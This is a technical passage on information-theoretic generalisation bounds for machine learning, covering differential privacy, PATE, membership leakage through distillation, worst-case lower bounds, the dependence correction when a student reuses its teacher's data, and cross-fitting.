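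Differential privacy makes it possible to group similar lists of counts. Dividing the range of each count into t intervals produces at most t^(q−1) groups, and identifying one takes at most (q − 1)·log t nats. Every dataset is then within (q − 1)n/t replacements of its group's representative, so privacy limits the remaining divergence to (q − 1)εn/t. Choosing t close to εn makes the total about (q − 1)·(1 + log(εn)). The information grows logarithmically with n, and the bound on the generalisation gap falls as √(log n/n).

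For binary records with ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, their simplest private bound on the mutual information is 7.9 nats, which limits the generalisation gap to 0.020. With a million records the limit falls to 0.0025, while the general bound σε/2 stays at 0.025. But the limit for 10,000 binary records is 0.021 even without privacy, so most of the improvement over the general bound comes from the records having only two possible values. With 10,000 records that can each take 100 values, the private limit rises to 0.20, far above the general bound.

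*On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, January 2026) tightened these limits by accounting for overlap between the output distributions of different groups. One of its bounds is based mainly on typical datasets, whose counts are close to their expected values. In the binary example, it gives about 5.5 nats and a gap of at most 0.017. The paper also bounds maximal leakage by (q − 1)·(1 + log(εn + 1)) for ε between 1/n and 1. In the same example, this limits the absolute gap to 0.024 with 95% probability, compared with 0.039 from max-information.

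These results are consistent with the randomised response example. That learner uses the pairing between inputs and labels, so each record must include both. The number of possible records is then at least 2n, and the logarithmic ceiling no longer gives a useful bound.

### Private teachers and PATE

Differential privacy is preserved under any processing that does not use the private data again. Suppose a teacher T is ε-private with respect to its training set S, and a student W is trained only on T's outputs on inputs independent of S. The student is then also ε-private with respect to S, so its expected gap on S is at most σε, regardless of its size or how long it trains. This argument fails if the student is trained on the private inputs, because W then depends on S directly as well as through T, and the bound needs the extra term I(S;W|T).

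The standard construction is PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). It has three steps:

- Split the private data into separate parts and train one ordinary teacher on each.
- For each public input, count the teachers' votes for each class, add Laplace noise to every count and return the class with the highest noisy count.
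- Train the student on the public inputs and the returned labels.

The individual teachers need not be private, because the student never sees them or their separate votes. Changing one private record affects only one teacher, so it moves at most one vote from one class to another. If the Laplace noise has scale 20, each returned label is 0.1-private. When 200 of 250 teachers choose one class and the other 50 choose a second, noise puts the second class ahead only about 0.1% of the time. When the teachers agree strongly, the noise can therefore protect individual records with little loss of accuracy. Papernot and colleagues also use this agreement to calculate a smaller privacy loss.

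Each label released to the student weakens the privacy guarantee. Suppose there are 50,000 private records and the student receives 100 labels from ten classes, each with ε = 0.1. Adding the privacy guarantees gives ε = 10, for which the gap bound is vacuous. Adding the information bounds instead gives at most 100 × 0.1²n/8, or 6,250 nats, and a gap bound of 0.25. But 100 labels from ten classes can carry at most 100·log 10, or 230 nats, which limits the gap to 0.048 even without noise. In this example, the noise protects individual records, while the small number of labels does more to guarantee a small average gap.

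### Membership leakage through ordinary distillation

Without a privacy mechanism, a student can reveal which examples its teacher was trained on, even if the student never saw them. A membership inference attack tries to identify those examples from a model's behaviour. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that distillation alone gave only limited protection against these attacks in several domains. Their attacks could succeed without querying the student on any of the teacher's training examples, by querying it on other inputs whose predictions those examples strongly influenced. The attacks worked best when the student's and teacher's datasets were similar, or when the attacker could insert examples into the teacher's data.

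In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues tested six distillation methods on language models from the older GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families. They split 11,000 instruction-following examples equally between teacher and student, with no duplicates across the two halves, and attacked the students to identify the teachers' examples. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training example higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

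The attacks reached an AUC of up to 0.98 on the GPT-2 teacher and 0.64 to 0.83 on students, depending on the distillation method. Confident identification was much harder. At a 5% false-positive rate, the attacks on GPT-2 students found only about 7% of the training examples on average. Zhang and colleagues also found that students reproduced 11.35% of the examples that their teachers had memorised.

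These results imply a minimum amount of information. In the supersample setting, an attacker can guess that the higher-scoring example in each pair was the one used for training, and the AUC is the probability that this guess is right. An AUC of 0.83 requires at least 0.24 nats of information per pair, so a generalisation bound based on I(W;U|Z̃) is at least 0.69. For an AUC of 0.64, the minimum is 0.04 nats per pair and the bound is at least 0.28. The actual generalisation gap could still be much smaller.

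Training the teacher with differential privacy prevents such attacks if ε is small enough. Under pure ε-privacy, a guess about one pair is right with probability at most exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)). An AUC of 0.83 would therefore require ε to be at least 1.6, while ε = 0.1 limits the AUC to 0.525. Steinke and colleagues use the same relationship to audit private training. From one run of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a proven upper limit of 4 on ε, they inferred that ε was at least 1.8. Such an audit can expose a false privacy claim, but the upper bound on information still depends on the proven limit.

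## Checking whether a bound says anything

A limit on mutual information is useful only if it is small compared with the number of examples, n. For a loss between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1. The basic bound, √(I(S;W)/(2n)), reaches 1 when I(S;W) = 2n nats, so it is vacuous at or above that value. This threshold is the same for any bounded loss, because a wider range raises the bound and the largest possible gap by the same factor.

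In practice, a bound needs far less information than this. The table shows the most information that still gives each limit for 0–1 loss.

| Limit on the gap | Nats per example | Nats for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 |

A bound below 1 can still be useless, because guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% error. For a classifier with no training errors, the basic bound guarantees a lower expected error than guessing only if the mutual information is below n/2 nats.

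By the same test, counting parameters rarely gives a useful bound for large networks. An 8-bit parameter can hold up to 5.5 nats, so the resulting bound is vacuous unless there are more than 2.8 examples per parameter. With a million parameters, bringing the bound down to 0.05 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

### Where the number comes from

Many generalisation bounds contain I(S;W) without giving it a value. An analyst can use such a bound to see which design choices may matter, but it gives no guarantee about a particular model. To get a value, the analyst can either prove an upper limit on I(S;W) from known facts about the learner, such as its noise level or privacy guarantee, or estimate I(S;W) from training runs.

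Estimates of I(S;W) are unreliable when the data or the weights have many dimensions. I(S;W) is a property of the joint distribution of datasets and models, and each training run gives only one sample from that distribution. A thousand samples require a thousand independent datasets, which would be more than enough to measure the generalisation gap directly.

Even a thousand runs may be almost useless for estimating I(S;W). If every dataset and every model in those runs is different, each observed model matches exactly one dataset. The simplest estimator, which treats observed frequencies as probabilities, then returns log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. It returns the same value for a learner that outputs random weights, for which I(S;W) is zero, and for one that copies its whole training set.

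More sophisticated estimators often search for a function F that makes the right side of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality large. Apart from sampling error, any F gives a lower limit on the mutual information, but a generalisation bound needs an upper limit. Using an underestimate makes the bound too small.

Rare events are especially easy to miss. Suppose a learner publishes its entire training set with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise outputs nothing. If the set contains 10,000 images with 10,000 nats of entropy each, the mutual information is 10,000 nats and the bound is 0.71. But there is about a 90% chance that the learner never publishes the set in a thousand runs, in which case the data contain no evidence of this information.

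The prediction-based measures are much easier to estimate, as explained earlier, but the result still has its own sampling error.

### Comparison with a held-out test set

The simplest alternative is to test the model on fresh examples that played no part in training or model selection. With 2,000 independent test examples and 0–1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error exceeds the test error by at most

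√(log 20/4,000) ≈ 0.027.

This holds for a model of any size and for any training method. When errors are rare, the exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. With 40 errors in 2,000 examples, the upper limit on the true error is about 2.6% from the binomial calculation and 4.7% from Hoeffding's inequality.

To match 0.027 with n = 10,000 training examples, the basic bound requires I(S;W) to be at most 15 nats, and even then it limits only the average gap. For the same 95% guarantee, the maximal leakage must be at most 12 nats. Few large models have a proven limit this low, so a fresh test set is usually better when data are plentiful.

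An information bound is more useful when people reuse the test set. Suppose a competition scores 100 submissions on the same 2,000 examples, and entrants choose each submission after seeing the replies to earlier ones. If each reply says only whether the submission beat a fixed baseline, the replies carry at most 69 nats about the test set. The final model's score is then too high by at most 0.13 on average. If the replies are error rates rounded to whole percentages, the limit rises to 0.34. The organiser can use this to choose a feedback rule before the competition starts.

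The bound also needs no held-out data, which matters for small datasets. With 100 patients, a test set of 20 gives a margin of 0.27 and leaves 80 for training. If an analyst instead uses all 100 to choose among 10 diagnostic rules written in advance, the chosen rule's true error exceeds its training error by at most 0.16 with 95% probability.

### Threshold classifiers

When I(S;W) is large, the learner may be overfitting, or it may generalise well while the bound is too loose to show it. Several impossibility results prove that I(S;W) must be large for some problems. To interpret them, we need to compare I(S;W) with the true generalisation gap.

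Bassily and colleagues study thresholds on N ordered points, which label every point below a cut-off 0 and the rest 1. They consider learners that always output a threshold and make no errors on training data that some threshold fits. For every such learner there is a data distribution with

I(S;W) ≥ c·(log log N)/n²,

where c is a positive constant. Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, remove the factor 1/n². They also construct classes of VC dimension d for which the information is at least of order d·log log(N/d).

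The proof uses samples that contain the lowest point n − 2 times, a point i labelled 0 and a higher point j labelled 1. The learner must place its cut-off between i and j. Induction on the size of the domain shows that, for some fixed value of i or j, varying the other point produces at least about ½·log₂ N distinct cut-offs. If that other point is drawn uniformly from values that produce distinct cut-offs, the output reveals its value. Identifying one of about log N possibilities takes about log log N nats. Randomised learners need a similar argument, using output distributions that nearly don't overlap.

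These learners generalise well, although the bound based on I(S;W) fails to show it. A threshold with no training errors can misclassify a new point only if that point falls between the highest training point labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. Among n + 1 random points, at most two can be in that position relative to the rest, so the expected error is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.0002 for n = 10,000.

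However, the lower limit grows extremely slowly. For inputs stored with 64 bits, log₂ log₂ N is only 6, so the result mainly matters for continuous inputs, where N is infinite. The result also holds only when the learner does not know the distribution of the inputs. Bassily and colleagues show that if the learner knows the distribution, any class of VC dimension d has an accurate learner with information of order d·log n. The supersample measure solves the problem for thresholds even when the learner does not know the distribution.

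### Stochastic convex optimisation

The failure is more serious in stochastic convex optimisation, where the learner chooses d weights from a bounded region to minimise the expected value of a convex loss with bounded slope. Its excess error, ε, is its expected loss on new data minus that of the best weights in the region. With n examples, well-tuned gradient descent achieves an excess error of order 1/√n for any d, but some methods that minimise the training loss need a number of examples proportional to d. A good generalisation bound should explain this difference.

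Haghifam and colleagues proved that information bounds fail for gradient descent. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* showed that bounds using I(S;W) fail for every accurate learner, and *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) showed the same for bounds using the supersample measure. The table gives orders of magnitude, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the information.

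| Result | Learners covered | Information, at least | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent with 2n² steps | n³ for I(S;W); n for I(W;U\|Z̃) | 1.5n²·2ⁿ |
| *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds* | Any learner that reaches excess error ε with n examples | d/(ε⁵n⁶) for I(S;W) and for the sum of I(W;Zᵢ) | Any d |
| Attias and colleagues | Any learner with excess error ε, with high probability | 1/ε² for I(W;U\|Z̃) | At least n² log n |

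In the construction by Haghifam and colleagues, each example is a string of random bits. About 1.5n² positions are zero in every training example. Gradient descent moves the weights at those positions by a distinctive amount, so an observer can locate the positions from the final weights. An unused example is very unlikely to be zero at all of those positions, so an observer who also has the supersample can identify almost every training example. The generalisation gap is still only of order 1/√n.

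Adding noise does not help, because even slight noise on so many weights changes the loss too much. The construction is extreme, though, since its formula gives 629 million weights even for n = 20.

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds* uses a much simpler problem. Each example has d coordinates, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. The loss is the squared distance from the weights to the example and can range from 0 to 4. Suppose the signs are set by fair coin flips, n = 100 and the learner outputs the sample average. Each coordinate of the average then carries about 3.0 nats of information about the sample, so the basic bound is vacuous once d reaches about 70. The true generalisation gap is 2/n, or 0.02, for any d.

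The general theorem covers every accurate learner, but the constant in its proof is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, too small to give a useful numerical limit. The theorem still shows that the information must grow in proportion to d when ε and n are fixed. It also applies to the sum of I(W;Zᵢ), so switching to the per-example measure does not avoid this growth.

The supersample measure never exceeds n·log 2, however large d is. Livni's *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds* left open whether some learner could reach the best possible accuracy with much less information than this. Attias and colleagues show that none can. The best learners need about 1/ε² examples, and the information is also at least of order 1/ε². The information per example therefore does not shrink as ε does, and the generalisation bound stays above a constant.

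An accurate learner must point its weights towards the unknown mean of the data, which it can estimate only from the sample, so its weights also point slightly towards each training example. In high dimensions, a fresh example rarely lines up with the weights by chance, so an attacker can recognise a constant fraction of the training set with few false positives.

The learner still generalises. When the loss is the negative inner product of the weights and the example, and both have length at most 1, any learner's expected generalisation gap is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000. An attacker can exploit the information in the weights, but that information implies little overfitting.

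A learner with spare data can reduce the mutual information between its output and the training set by training on a random subset of about 1/ε² examples and ignoring the rest. The bound then shrinks as n grows, but the learner loses any accuracy the other examples could have added.

Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, extend the attack to other ways of measuring distance. They also show that classification is different, because every class of VC dimension d has a learner that leaves at most about d·log² n of its n training examples identifiable. When n is much larger than d, these examples are a small fraction of the data, which is consistent with the success of the supersample measure for thresholds.

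### Tasks that require memorising irrelevant data

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* proves a different kind of lower limit. In one of its tasks, each example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes some of the bits and leaves the others random, and the learner must identify which cluster a new string came from.

If a cluster has only one training example, the learner cannot tell which bits are fixed, so it has to retain most of the string, including the random bits. The paper proves that any learner whose test error is within a small constant of the best achievable must retain on the order of nd bits of information about its training data. This holds even after conditioning on the exact data distribution, so most of the retained information is about the particular sample and irrelevant to the task.

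Here, unlike in the convex problems, accuracy does not imply a small gap. Suppose there are n equally likely clusters. About 37% of new strings come from clusters absent from the training data, and the learner can do little better than guess their labels. If it stores its training examples and labels them all correctly, its gap is at least about 0.37. The basic bound is still vacuous for large d, but here the information and the gap are both large.

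More data can reduce the need to memorise. With several examples from each cluster, a learner can see which bits stay the same and discard the rest. For some of these tasks, once there is enough data, the information needed for a given accuracy grows with log d instead of d.

All these lower limits are worst-case results. For each learner, there is a difficult distribution, but a learner designed for one known distribution could output the best model without looking at the data. The limits therefore do not rule out a useful information bound for a particular learner on a particular dataset.

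### Whether finer measures avoid the problem

One can instead measure only the information in the loss differences, rather than all the information in the weights. Each difference is between the model's loss on a training example and its loss on that example's unused partner. Lower limits on the information in the weights do not apply to this smaller quantity.

In *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel (2026) tested this reply for linear predictors with smooth convex losses, such as logistic loss, when the number of weights is at least proportional to n. The learner must be accurate on every distribution in a family, using close to the fewest examples that make this possible. Yueksel proves that, for some distribution in the family, the loss differences of any such learner carry on the order of n bits of information. Standard bounds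 multiply the range of the loss by the square root of the information per pair, so they cannot fall to zero as n grows. Yet the generalisation gap is at most 4L/√n, where L is the steepest slope of the loss.

The sample average again shows why, if the loss is minus the inner product of the weights and the example, plus a penalty on large weights. Each training example makes up 1/n of the average, which lowers its loss by about 1/n relative to its partner's. When the data have mean close to zero, the other examples add fluctuations of order 1/√(nd) to this difference. If d = 64n, these fluctuations are several times smaller than 1/n, so the sign of the loss difference usually reveals which example the learner used, even though the difference is tiny.

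In experiments with d = 64n and between 50 and 3,000 training examples, Yueksel estimated that the loss differences carried about 0.9 bits per pair, out of a maximum of 1. These were lower estimates, so they can support the claim that the information is large. For the sample average, the standard bound was at least about 2.1, which is more than the largest possible gap of 2. The bound was between 128 and 6,290 times the true gap.

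Scaling the bound by the root mean square of the loss differences, instead of their range, restores the correct rate. But this root mean square is already an upper bound on the gap without any information term. In the experiments with the sample average, it was only 12–13% above the true gap, and measuring information did not improve the bound.

The theorem guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per pair in one standard case, so the evidence that the failure is numerically large comes from the experiments. It also applies only near the smallest possible sample size and does not cover every finer measure. It leaves out the binary Jensen–Shannon bounds, bounds scaled by stability, and methods that compress the weights before measuring information.

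*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) applies such compression by randomly projecting the weights into a lower-dimensional space, rounding the result and measuring the information in this simplified model. The losses in these convex problems depend on inner products, which a random projection roughly preserves while removing much of the detail that identifies training examples. The paper shows that this resolves the failure of supersample bounds on known convex counterexamples. The original weights can still reveal the training data, so the smaller bound gives no assurance about privacy.

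## Adding the correction when a student learns from a teacher's labels

How much a student can overfit depends on how the original data reach it. The n examples in S determine the teacher T. The teacher labels m inputs to make the training set S′, from which the student W learns. If the inputs are new, the dependence forms a single chain, S → T → S′ → W, so all the student's information about S comes through the teacher. If the inputs come from S, the data also reach the student without passing through the teacher.

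The analyst must also choose which gap to bound. Since the student learns to copy its teacher, a natural loss is disagreement, which is 1 if the two label an input differently and 0 otherwise. The disagreement gap is the expected disagreement on new inputs minus the average on the student's training inputs. The other option is to use the true labels and compare the student's error rate on new data with its error rate on S, the teacher's training data.

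| Student's inputs | Gap to limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Disagreement, measured on the m inputs | √(2σ²I(S′;W\|T)/m) |
| Reused from S | Disagreement, measured on the n inputs in S | √(2σ²(I(S;T) + I(S;W\|T))/n) |
| Fresh | Error against the true labels in S | √(2σ²I(S;T)/n) |

### Fresh inputs need no correction

Suppose the student's inputs are independent draws that played no part in building the teacher. For any fixed teacher t, the labelled examples in S′ are then independent as well, because each label depends only on its own input and on t. This remains true if the teacher samples its labels at random, as long as it does so separately for each input. Disagreement with t is an ordinary loss, so the basic theorem applies to the student and its m examples. Averaging over teachers gives

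|E[disagreement gap]| ≤ √(2σ²I(S′;W|T)/m).

The last step uses the fact that the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. Xu and Raginsky use the same argument for their two-stage classifier, where the second half of the data is still an independent sample once the first half is fixed.

Neither S nor n appears in this bound, so it holds even if the teacher memorised all of its training data. A student whose weights take up 200 bits can carry at most 138.6 nats of information about anything, so with 20,000 fresh inputs and 0–1 loss, the disagreement gap is at most 0.0589.

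The information can also be zero for a student that learns a great deal. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear student learning from a fixed linear teacher exactly recovers the teacher's weights if there are at least as many examples as input dimensions. T then determines W, so I(S′;W|T) = 0 and the bound correctly gives a disagreement gap of zero.

Rotated or cropped copies of the teacher's training images do not count as fresh, and neither do documents retrieved because they resemble examples in S. We can keep only the inputs on which the teacher is confident, since that rule depends only on T and the input, but the bound then covers disagreement only on inputs that would pass the same filter.

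When unlabelled inputs are plentiful, a held-out test set is again the simpler option, and the teacher can label it without human help. With 20,000 extra inputs, the margin is 0.009 at 95% confidence.

### From disagreement to true error

A student that agrees with its teacher can still be wrong. Let R(W) and R(T) be the true error rates of student and teacher. Whenever the student is wrong about an input, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree, so

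R(W) ≤ R(T) + P(W and T disagree on a new input).

If the teacher is wrong on 5% of inputs and the student disagrees with it on 8%, the student's error rate is at most 13%. It could be as low as 3%, because some disagreements may correct the teacher's mistakes.

This inequality is most useful when students copy their teachers closely, which they often fail to do. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles of image classifiers on half of the CIFAR-100 training set and distilled them into single networks. Even the best students agreed with their teachers on only about 85% of test images. At that level of agreement, the inequality allows a student's accuracy to be up to about 15 percentage points below its teacher's. In other experiments, where student and teacher had the same architecture, some students were more accurate than their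 teachers because they had failed to copy them.

The same reasoning can bound the teacher's error through the student's. A large network's error is at most a small network's error plus their disagreement, so an analyst can distil a network that is too complex to analyse and bound the small network's error instead. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) develops this idea. The analyst can measure disagreement from inputs alone, without true labels, and the paper uses data augmentation to supply more inputs. The complexity of the small network's class can then replace that of the large one as the main term in the bound.

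Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Double Descent*, give a more detailed bound for a fixed teacher that labels fresh inputs. With high probability, the student's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the sum of three terms:

- an estimation error of order √(log(N/δ)/m), where N is the number of possible students and δ is the allowed failure probability;
- the extra disagreement with the teacher that even the best available student cannot avoid;
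- the teacher's own approximation error.

In the first term, log N plays the same role as the student's information in the mutual-information bound. More unlabelled inputs reduce this term but leave the other two unchanged. The third term can be small even if the teacher is overconfident, because the teacher can approximate a sharpened version of the true class probabilities, even one that puts all the probability on the most likely class. This helps explain why hard labels can be enough.

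In the ImageNet experiment, a large teacher learned from about 256,000 labelled images and then labelled about a million others. Small students trained on the teacher's labels beat equally small networks trained on the original 256,000 images. The same happened on a dataset of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10, where the student had only 33,500 images.

### Reused inputs need the correction

Treating the teacher as fixed while reusing its training inputs can give a false bound. For example, a teacher might output 1 for every input in its training set S and 0 for everything else, while the student always outputs 1. They agree on all of S and, if the inputs are continuous, disagree on every new input, so the disagreement gap is 1. But the student does not depend on the data, so I(S;W|T) = 0, and the bound for fresh inputs would wrongly limit the gap to zero.

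That bound fails because fixing this teacher also fixes the inputs in S, so they are no longer independent draws from the original distribution. To avoid the problem, we can treat the teacher and student as a single output, (T, W), of a learner that received S. For every fixed pair, disagreement on a random input lies between 0 and 1, so the basic theorem applies. The information it requires is

I(S;T,W) = I(S;T) + I(S;W|T),

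and the disagreement gap is at most

√(2σ²(I(S;T) + I(S;W|T))/n).

The first term, I(S;T), is the dependence correction. The second term is the information the student adds by using S directly. It includes anything the student learns from the true labels, so the formula still holds if the student trains on a mixture of true labels and teacher outputs.

This bound is derived from Xu and Raginsky's composition rule, which earlier gave the total for several learners sharing one dataset. Xu and Raginsky do not discuss distillation. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) takes a different approach, based on the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's training processes. A later section covers that approach.

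The correction is sometimes unnecessary when the gap is in the student's error against the true labels. The teacher does not appear in that loss, so the bound depends only on I(S;W). A 200-bit student can carry at most 138.6 nats about S, including anything it learns through its teacher. With n = 20,000, its gap against the true labels is therefore at most 0.0589, even if the teacher memorised all of S.

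The correction is needed again if the known limit covers only the information about S that the student adds to the teacher's. Suppose an engineer considers 1,000 ways of pruning the teacher and uses S to choose the best one for making the student. The choice adds at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, but the student keeps most of the teacher's weights and may keep most of the teacher's information about S. The bound on the student's generalisation gap must then include I(S;T).

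### How much the student inherits

The correction is an upper limit on what the teacher can pass on, and the real amount may be much smaller. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters and a student with 1.4 billion on the same million passages of web text. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the student memorised 0.07%, and a baseline network of the student's size, trained without a teacher, memorised 0.17%.

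The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. Training the student on text generated by the teacher, rather than on the teacher's probabilities, passed on 2.7 times as many of these passages. These low rates do not give an upper bound on I(S;W), because word-for-word copying is only one form of information about S.

Reusing the data sometimes makes no difference to the final student. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) analyses a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression. The teacher uses all the input variables and the student only some of them, and both learn from one fixed dataset. Under standard conditions, a student trained on the teacher's predictions converges to the same weights as one trained on the true labels. The two students therefore carry the same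 information about S and have the same generalisation gap. Distillation does change the speed of convergence, because the teacher's predictions are less noisy than individual labels.

### Testing a student on its teacher's training data

Suppose a student is trained only on a teacher's outputs for fresh inputs, then tested on S with the true labels. Its score can be too high even though it never trained on S, as happened with the student that copied the best of 1,000 coin flippers. By the data-processing inequality, I(S;W) ≤ I(S;T), so the student's gap on S is at most √(2σ²I(S;T)/n), regardless of its size or the number of training inputs. If the student's size gives a smaller upper bound on I(S;W), the analyst can use that instead.

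Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, show how much information a teacher can pass to its students. They trained a GPT-2 classifier as the teacher to memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each with a random label from 1,000 classes. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest.

| Share of sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the teacher's other sequences |
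|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The sequences and labels were independent, so the student could learn about the labels it had not seen only through the teacher. In the last row, the student's error on 1,200 sequences it had not seen was 0.65 lower than it would be on newly drawn ones. If that result is typical, the basic bound implies that the student carried at least about 1,000 nats of information about those 1,200 examples.

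This can happen in logistic regression, for example. A teacher with 1,600-dimensional inputs memorised about 2,000 random labels. A student that received the teacher's raw scores for 80% of the examples had just enough equations to solve for all the teacher's weights. It became a copy of the teacher, so it labelled at least 99% of the remaining examples correctly.

The temperature used to soften the labels affects how much information leaks to the student. When Behrens and Zdeborová used a very low temperature, the soft labels became almost identical to hard ones, and the students learned little that was specific to the teacher. Higher temperatures made it easier to recover the teacher and its memorised labels. Borkar and colleagues, however, found that a higher temperature reduced word-for-word copying, possibly because their student trained on the original passages, where softer targets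 make the exact next token less prominent.

The same leakage can inflate benchmark scores. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained teachers on the answers to test questions and found that students distilled on other datasets scored far above chance on those questions.

Later work found smaller effects. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on questions from the science benchmark GPQA, then distilled it into students using unrelated material. They also distilled a teacher that had not been trained on the benchmark, to separate leakage from the general effects of distillation.

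A student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 31.3% after training on the benchmark-trained teacher's answers to general instructions, and 26.3% after training on the clean teacher's answers, a difference of ten answers on the 198 test questions. When the students trained only on number sequences, the scores were 29.8% and 28.3%, a difference of three answers. A three-answer difference is too small to establish leakage on its own. The same comparison on another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, showed a larger difference of 8.9 percentage points, but the teacher had trained on separate questions from that benchmark, so the gain could reflect useful knowledge of the task rather than leaked answers.

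### A worked example

A team has 20,000 labelled examples and 1,024 candidate teachers, all frozen before anyone looked at the data. It uses the examples to choose the best candidate, which then labels the same 20,000 inputs for a 200-bit student. The loss is 0–1 disagreement. The choice of teacher carries at most log 1,024, or 6.9 nats, and the student adds at most 138.6 nats. With the correction, the limit on the disagreement gap is

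√((6.9 + 138.6)/40,000) = 0.0603.

Without the correction it would be 0.0589. The table compares this design with some alternatives.

| Teacher | Student's inputs | Correction (nats) | Limit on the disagreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen without using S | All 20,000 | 0 | 0.0589 |
| Best of 1,024 on S | The same 20,000 | 6.9 | 0.0603 |
| Best of 1,024 on half of S | The other 10,000 | 0 | 0.083 |
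| 0.1-private with respect to S | The same 20,000 | 100 | 0.077 |
| A million 16-bit weights trained on S | The same 20,000 | 11 million | 17 (vacuous) |

The correction barely changes the bound for the best of 1,024, because the teacher's information is small compared with the student's and the two are added inside the square root. Setting aside half the data avoids the correction but halves the number of inputs, which raises the bound far more.

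The private teacher's 100 nats come from the ceiling ε²n/2. The tighter ceiling, ε²n/8, lowers the correction to 25 nats and the limit to 0.064. For the teacher with a million weights, counting the bits in the weights gives a useless ceiling of 11 million nats. Unless the team can prove a much lower ceiling, it should train the student on data the teacher has not seen. The limit is then 0.083 for any teacher.

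For this student, splitting the data in half gives a tighter generalisation bound than reusing it only if the upper bound on the teacher's information exceeds the student's, which is 138.6 nats. This comparison ignores accuracy, and a teacher trained on half the data may be worse.

If the student instead trained only on fresh inputs labelled by the best of 1,024, its gap against the true labels in S would be at most √(6.9/40,000), or 0.013, even if the student had billions of weights.

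### Cross-fitting

Splitting the data once means that the student never trains on the teacher's half. Cross-fitting avoids this by rotating the roles. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, applied it to distillation in three steps:

- Divide the data into B equal parts, called folds.
- For each fold, train a teacher on all the other folds and use it to label only that one.
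- Train a single student on all the folds together.

Every example then has a label from a teacher that did not train on it. Dao and colleagues treat the teacher as an estimate of the true class probabilities. They prove that when teacher and student share all their data, the student's error depends on the teacher's accuracy and on the complexity of both model classes. The teacher's complexity matters because its predictions on its training data may differ greatly from those on new data.

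They also construct a problem where this difference keeps the error of ordinary distillation above a constant no matter how much data is used, while the error under cross-fitting tends to zero. In general, cross-fitting removes the teacher's complexity from the bound, although the bound still depends on the teacher's accuracy. If the VC dimension of the teacher's class is 100 times that of the student's class, removing the teacher's complexity can shrink the main complexity term by a factor of about 10.

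Their experiments used small models by current standards. On a credit-risk dataset, with random forests as students and a 500-tree forest as the teacher, cross-fitting raised the student's AUC by up to 4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, they switched off data augmentation so that the teachers would overfit, and trained an 8-layer student with teachers of 14 to 56 layers. Cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers. Cross-fitting and a second technique, which uses the true labels to correct the teacher's errors, together improved accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points.

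The mutual-information argument also applies to cross-fitting, because each fold is independent of the teacher that labels it and so counts as fresh data for measuring disagreement with that teacher. In the worked example, the limit on the average disagreement gap is 0.083 with two folds and 0.13 with five, even for teachers with a million weights. The limit is higher with five folds because each fold has only 4,000 inputs, and the student's 138.6 nats might all be about a single fold.

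Even with cross-fitting, information about a fold can reach the student through the teachers, because each fold helps train the teachers that label the other folds, and the student learns from those labels. An upper bound based on the student's size covers this indirect information, but a bound on what the student learns directly from each fold does not.

For the best of 1,024 frozen candidates, reusing all the data gives a lower limit, 0.0603. Cross-fitting gives a better guarantee when the teacher may carry a lot of information. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the teachers' true error, since the analyst can test each teacher on the fold left out of its training. Its main drawback is that the team has to train B teachers.

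Practitioners still use cross-fitting, mainly because it gives better labels. *GoiBERT* (2026), a compact Vietnamese language model, learned from a teacher with 559 million parameters. Its developers used five folds because a teacher that size tends to give almost all the probability to the known answer on its own training examples, so its labels for those examples contain little beyond the answer.

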